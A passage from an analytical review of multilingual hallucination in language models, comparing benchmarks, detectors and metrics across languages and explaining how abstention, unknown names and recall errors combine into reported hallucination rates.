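Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of four-option questions and gives it in all six languages, but is wrong about the other 40%. If it picks among the three wrong options at random in each language, all six answers will match on only 0.4% of the questions it gets wrong, so a unanimous answer will be right 99.7% of the time. But if it holds a false belief on half of those questions and gives the same wrong answer in every language, a unanimous answer will be right only 75% of the time.

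If a model uses one store of facts for all languages, as the shared-signal view suggests, it will probably make many of the same errors in each. Checking for agreement across languages would then mainly remove random variation. This is still useful, because Piratla and colleagues found that much of the difference between languages came from such variation. But it would not correct a familiarity signal that wrongly encourages an answer in every language, or catch a guess based on how a name sounds.

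Locally known names create the opposite problem, because the model may answer correctly in one language and give the same wrong answer in the others. None of MKA's three language sets includes Bengali, so if someone asks in Bengali about a singer whom the model knows only from Bengali text, the method discards the one language in which the model could have answered. The model may then abstain or, if its guesses in the other languages happen to match, give a wrong answer with high confidence. Sun and colleagues got better results with related languages than with randomly chosen ones, perhaps because text in related languages is more likely to cover the same people and places.

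## Whether models hallucinate more in low-resource languages

Studies that measured hallucination have conflicting results on whether it is worse in low-resource languages, a common claim in papers on multilingual models. In one comparison of 30 languages, Sindhi had the lowest rate, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. In another, rates in Icelandic were many times those in English. In a third, almost no answers in Tamil were acceptable, while in an older study, Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest rates. If hallucination is worse in low-resource languages, one possible reason is that familiarity signals work less well in them, so models attempt questions about unfamiliar names.

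Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted. Some counted hallucinated tokens, some counted answers with at least one error, and some counted every question a model failed to answer fully and correctly. The studies also differ in whether models had to recall facts.

### Counting tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates hallucination in realistic use. GPT-4 wrote two questions about each article in a sample of Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. Eleven open models from six families, all with under 10 billion parameters, then gave long answers to the resulting 51,133 questions.

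Checking so many answers by hand was impractical, so the researchers trained a detector. They took about 30,000 English passages with deliberately inserted errors, machine-translated them into the 30 languages and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to mark the hallucinated tokens. The detector reads the Wikipedia article along with the answer. Because it makes mistakes, the researchers corrected its counts:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{P \cdot D}{R \cdot N}$$

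$D$ is the number of tokens the detector flags, and $N$ is the total number of tokens in the answers. $P$ is precision, the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and $R$ is recall, the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector flags. Multiplying by $P$ removes the expected false alarms, and dividing by $R$ corrects for the hallucinations the detector misses.

Averaged over languages, the models hallucinated between 7% and 12% of their tokens. The rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%. It did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia. The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the hallucination rate was unrelated to length.

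These results contradict the common claim only if the corrected counts are comparable between languages. Ul Islam and colleagues tested this in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish by having human annotators label passages into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 59% in Chinese to 73% in Turkish. It was higher in all five languages when they used GPT-4's own record of its errors instead. They relied on GPT-4's labels for the other 25 languages because the formula depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, and because the rates based on the two sets of labels had a correlation of 0.83.

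The correlation offers limited reassurance because both sets of rates start from the same flagged tokens and differ only in the correction. Switching to human labels lowered one German rate from 11.5% to 8.7% and raised one Turkish rate from 10.6% to 11.9%. Changes of this size can reverse the order of two languages, and Sindhi and Hebrew had no human labels.

The formula also assumes that precision is the same on real answers as on the test passages, but precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On test passages where 30% of the tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 86%. If a model's true rate is 5% in one language and 15% in another, the formula estimates about 10% and 18%, so a threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. If the detector's false-alarm rate also varies by language,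 it could completely hide a real relationship between hallucination and a language's resources.

The questions differ between languages too, because they come from each language's own Wikipedia. A small Wikipedia may mostly cover famous subjects, and a question in Sindhi about a capital city is probably easier than one in German about a minor composer. Harder questions in high-resource languages could cancel out the effect of models' weaker knowledge in low-resource ones.

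A token can also be labeled as hallucinated without being part of a false statement. The labels include subjective and unverifiable content, which together made up 32% of the passages that the human annotators marked. An answer that praises a city's charm could therefore raise the hallucination rate without getting any fact wrong.

Ul Islam and colleagues also report that models supporting more languages hallucinate more, with a correlation of 0.88. The p-value of 0.049 implies only five data points, so a single unusual model could account for the correlation.

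### Counting answers

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) did find the expected pattern. They gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. Their classifiers then marked the parts of each response that the passage did not support. Each table cell gives the share of hallucinated tokens, followed by the share of answers with at least one.

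| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% / 1% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 9% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

Every model hallucinated most in Icelandic, both per token and per answer, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. For the smallest model, the Icelandic rate is about twice the Danish rate per token but only slightly higher per answer.

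Answer length affects the two measures differently. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with one claim has a 5% chance of containing an error and an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance, even though the rate per claim is the same. The models that ul Islam and colleagues tested wrote more in high-resource languages, so counting answers with errors would have made those languages look worse.

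Thoresen and Smart warn that tokenizers split words in low-resource languages into more pieces, which may inflate the hallucination rate per token. But if the tokenizer splits true and false words equally finely, this should have no effect, because the number of hallucinated tokens and the total number of tokens grow in proportion. Finer splitting is more likely to inflate the rate per answer. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of tokens, it will flag at least one token in about 5% of correct ten-token answers and 10% of correct twenty-token answers.

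The researchers also acknowledge that their classifier may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. Its F1 scores for unsupported tokens were similar in Danish (87%) and German (86%), yet hallucination rates were higher in Danish, so uneven classifier quality is unlikely to explain that difference. The researchers give no such scores for Icelandic, which has the highest hallucination rates.

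A detector that is good at comparing models may still be poor at comparing languages. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models as hallucination detectors, found that the order of the models was stable across languages. That stability is not enough to compare hallucination rates in Danish and Icelandic, which requires one detector to make similar errors in both. Detectors that read a model's internal states may also have less signal to use in languages where the model recalls facts poorly, which Alvi and colleagues suggest is why theirs did worst in Amharic.

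Even if the Icelandic rates are accurate, they are weak evidence about familiarity signals. The passage contains the answer, so a model can respond correctly about someone who wasn't in its training data. It may also make errors because it reads or writes Icelandic badly.

### Counting only complete answers

In *CCL-XCoT*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on English material that included questions about Singaporean culture, then tested them on translated questions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Language experts passed a response as "hallucination-free" only if it answered the question fully and contained no factual errors. In Tamil, 1% of Gemma's answers and 2% of Llama's passed.

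This measure is closer to accuracy than to hallucination, so the other 98% or 99% did not necessarily contain invented facts. One question asks what Singapore's "kampong spirit" is and where it originated. An answer fails if it leaves out the origins, even if it correctly describes the spirit as the sense of community in traditional villages. Presumably "I don't know" would fail too, so a model could not improve its score by abstaining when it should.

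Over 90% of the bad answers in Tamil had nothing to do with the question, which suggests that the model failed to understand the question or lost its ability to respond in Tamil when it was fine-tuned on English. These errors look different from those that a misleading familiarity signal produces, such as Claude wrongly crediting a paper to Andrej Karpathy.

Comparing Malay with Chinese is more interesting for questions about names. The last two rows of the table show the smaller models after they were trained to reason and answer in English before answering in the question's language.

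| Model | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, English fine-tuning | 16% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English fine-tuning | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 24% |
| Gemma 7B, answers in English first | 55% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers in English first | 41% | 50% | 43% |

Malay beats Chinese in the first three rows, which the amount of training text can't easily explain, since the web has far more Chinese text than Malay. Zheng and colleagues attribute Malay's lead to the vocabulary it shares with English. Malay also uses Latin letters, so a term such as "cendol", a local dessert, can look the same in a Malay question as in the English fine-tuning data. The failed-trigger view predicts this kind of advantage.

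If the failed-trigger view is right, answering in English first should help Chinese and Tamil most, because the model converts the names into their English spellings. This held in Llama, where Chinese gained 46 points, Tamil 41 and Malay 23. In Gemma, all three gained between 37 and 39 points, which does not fit that prediction. The training also included 3,000 worked examples for each language, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in Chinese, Malay or Tamil at all.

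### Swahili and Yoruba in an older benchmark

Swahili and Yoruba had the lowest hallucination rates in NoMIRACL, an 18-language benchmark that Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Knowing When You Don't Know*. Native speakers wrote the questions. For each one, a search system found up to ten Wikipedia passages, and the native speakers checked whether any contained the answer. Some questions had such a passage, and others did not. A model had to reply either that the answer was present or "I don't know".

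The hallucination rate here is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model's output states that an answer is present. Thakur and colleagues suggest that Swahili and Yoruba have low rates because their Wikipedias are small, so the search returns fewer passages that come close to answering the question, which makes the results easier for models to reject.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B does not reliably recognise the answer even when it is there. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates with the signal-detection formulas, where a "yes" is a claim that the answer is present.

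| Language | Claims an absent answer is present | Misses an answer that is present | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Yoruba | 23.6% | 50.0% | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Bengali | 63.2% | 20.4% | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% | 0.3 | −0.8 |

Mistral hallucinated least in Swahili, mainly because it said "I don't know" so often, including for more than half of the answerable questions. Its discrimination, $d'$, was considerably worse than in English, although the hallucination rate alone would suggest the opposite. Discrimination was also poor in Telugu and Bengali, but there Mistral tended to claim that an answer was present, so its hallucination rates were high.

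Low-resource languages can have the highest or the lowest rates in the same model. GPT-3.5's rate was 25.2% in Swahili and 95.2% in Bengali. Part of Mistral's weakness in Telugu and Bengali could be an artefact of the researchers keeping only the first 375 tokens of each passage. Those tokens cover less text when the tokenizer splits words into many pieces, so the cut may have removed some answers.

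The prompt also changed how the languages ranked by hallucination rate. When Mistral had to explain its reasoning before answering, the rate fell from 74.0% to 36.4% in Telugu but rose from 14.8% to 22.8% in Swahili. Spanish then had the lowest rate, at 16.8%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt cut the average share of missed answers from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised the average hallucination rate from 40.0% to 55.9%.

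Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the rates are now of historical interest. The design is still better than most later ones because it measures both kinds of error. But like the Icelandic test, it measures a model's ability to find an answer in a text rather than its familiarity with a name.

### How three causes can produce the same rate

When a model answers from memory, its hallucination rate depends on how many of the names it knows, how often it answers when it doesn't know a name, and how often it makes mistakes about names it does know. Let $u$ be the share of questions about unknown names, $a$ the chance that the model answers such a question, and $e$ the chance that it gives a wrong answer about a known name. If its answers about unknown names are always wrong, then

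$$\text{hallucination rate} = u \cdot a + (1 - u) \cdot e$$

The numbers in the table are hypothetical. They assume that the model always answers questions about names it knows.

| Case | $u$ | $a$ | $e$ | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| More unknown names | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 34% | 42% |
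| Answers more often about unknown names | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| More mistakes about known names | 20% | 30% | 17.5% | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| More unknown names, but answers less often about them | 60% | 10% | 5% | 8% | 17% | 54% |

Raising the share of unknown names from 20% to 60% doubles the hallucination rate, from 10% to 20%, even with the same familiarity signal and threshold, because the model encounters three times as many unknown names. A 20% rate could equally arise because the model answers too readily or retrieves wrong facts about familiar names, as Gemma did when it placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

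In the last row, the model knows as few names as in the second row but answers only 10% of the questions about unknown ones. Its hallucination rate is 8%, lower than in the first language, but 17% of its answers are wrong, compared with 12% in the first language. So even with perfect labels, two researchers could disagree about which language is worse if one divides by all questions and the other by only the answered ones.

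Only $a$ depends directly on the familiarity signal, and it also depends on the threshold. If, as the failed-trigger view holds, the model can't recall anything about a known person when the name is in an unfamiliar script, that name counts towards $u$. The model may then abstain on 70% of such names, the same rate as for people it doesn't know. Hallucinations would become more common in Hindi even though the signal correctly indicated, for every name, whether the model could recall facts under that spelling.

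The rates ul Islam and colleagues report for recall combine all three quantities, each of which may vary between languages. Their flat pattern is therefore no evidence that familiarity signals work equally well in every language, just as a steep rise in low-resource languages would have been no evidence that the signals fail there. The Tamil results are even harder to interpret because the failures also include incomplete answers and probably abstentions.

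NoMIRACL comes closest to isolating $a$. On its unanswerable questions $u$ is 100%, so the hallucination rate equals $a$, and the answerable questions help separate discrimination from the threshold. An equivalent test for names would match people the model doesn't know with people it does. The false-premise and identity tests described earlier have parts of this design, but neither measures abstention about unknown names in several languages.

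### Current frontier models

Most of these rates come from small or old models, and newer ones might abstain more reliably. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested five larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 203 languages. The models had to write stories, converse with a language learner, translate and write code, and were explicitly allowed to refuse if they could not do a task reliably. In most cases they attempted the task at least 94% of the time, and often more than 98%, but their results were much less reliable. Claude, the best model for code, produced working programs only 85.5% of the time.

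The models also described their own abilities inconsistently. When asked in 20 different ways which languages it supported, Llama 4 Maverick listed from 1 to 183 languages. In the terms used above, $a$ seems to be high when a model's weakness is the language itself. But a model that overestimates its ability in Yoruba might still recognise that it doesn't know a particular Yoruba singer, which none of these tasks test.

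*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's factual recall on ECLeKTic, the benchmark of locally documented facts, in 12 languages. Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and unsure on 55.2%. If the remaining 32.7% were right, about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong, so the model looks fairly unreliable when unsure responses are excluded. These figures combine all 12 languages, so Mythos Preview could be unsure about most Hindi questions and still be overconfident in Indonesian.

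The tendency to answer also changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. The extra right answers suggest that the older model had abstained on some questions it could have answered, an error the simple formula leaves out. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, reports that Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rose to 50% because the model answers more often when it is uncertain. A ranking of languages based on one model could easily change with the next, even if familiarity signals stayed the same.
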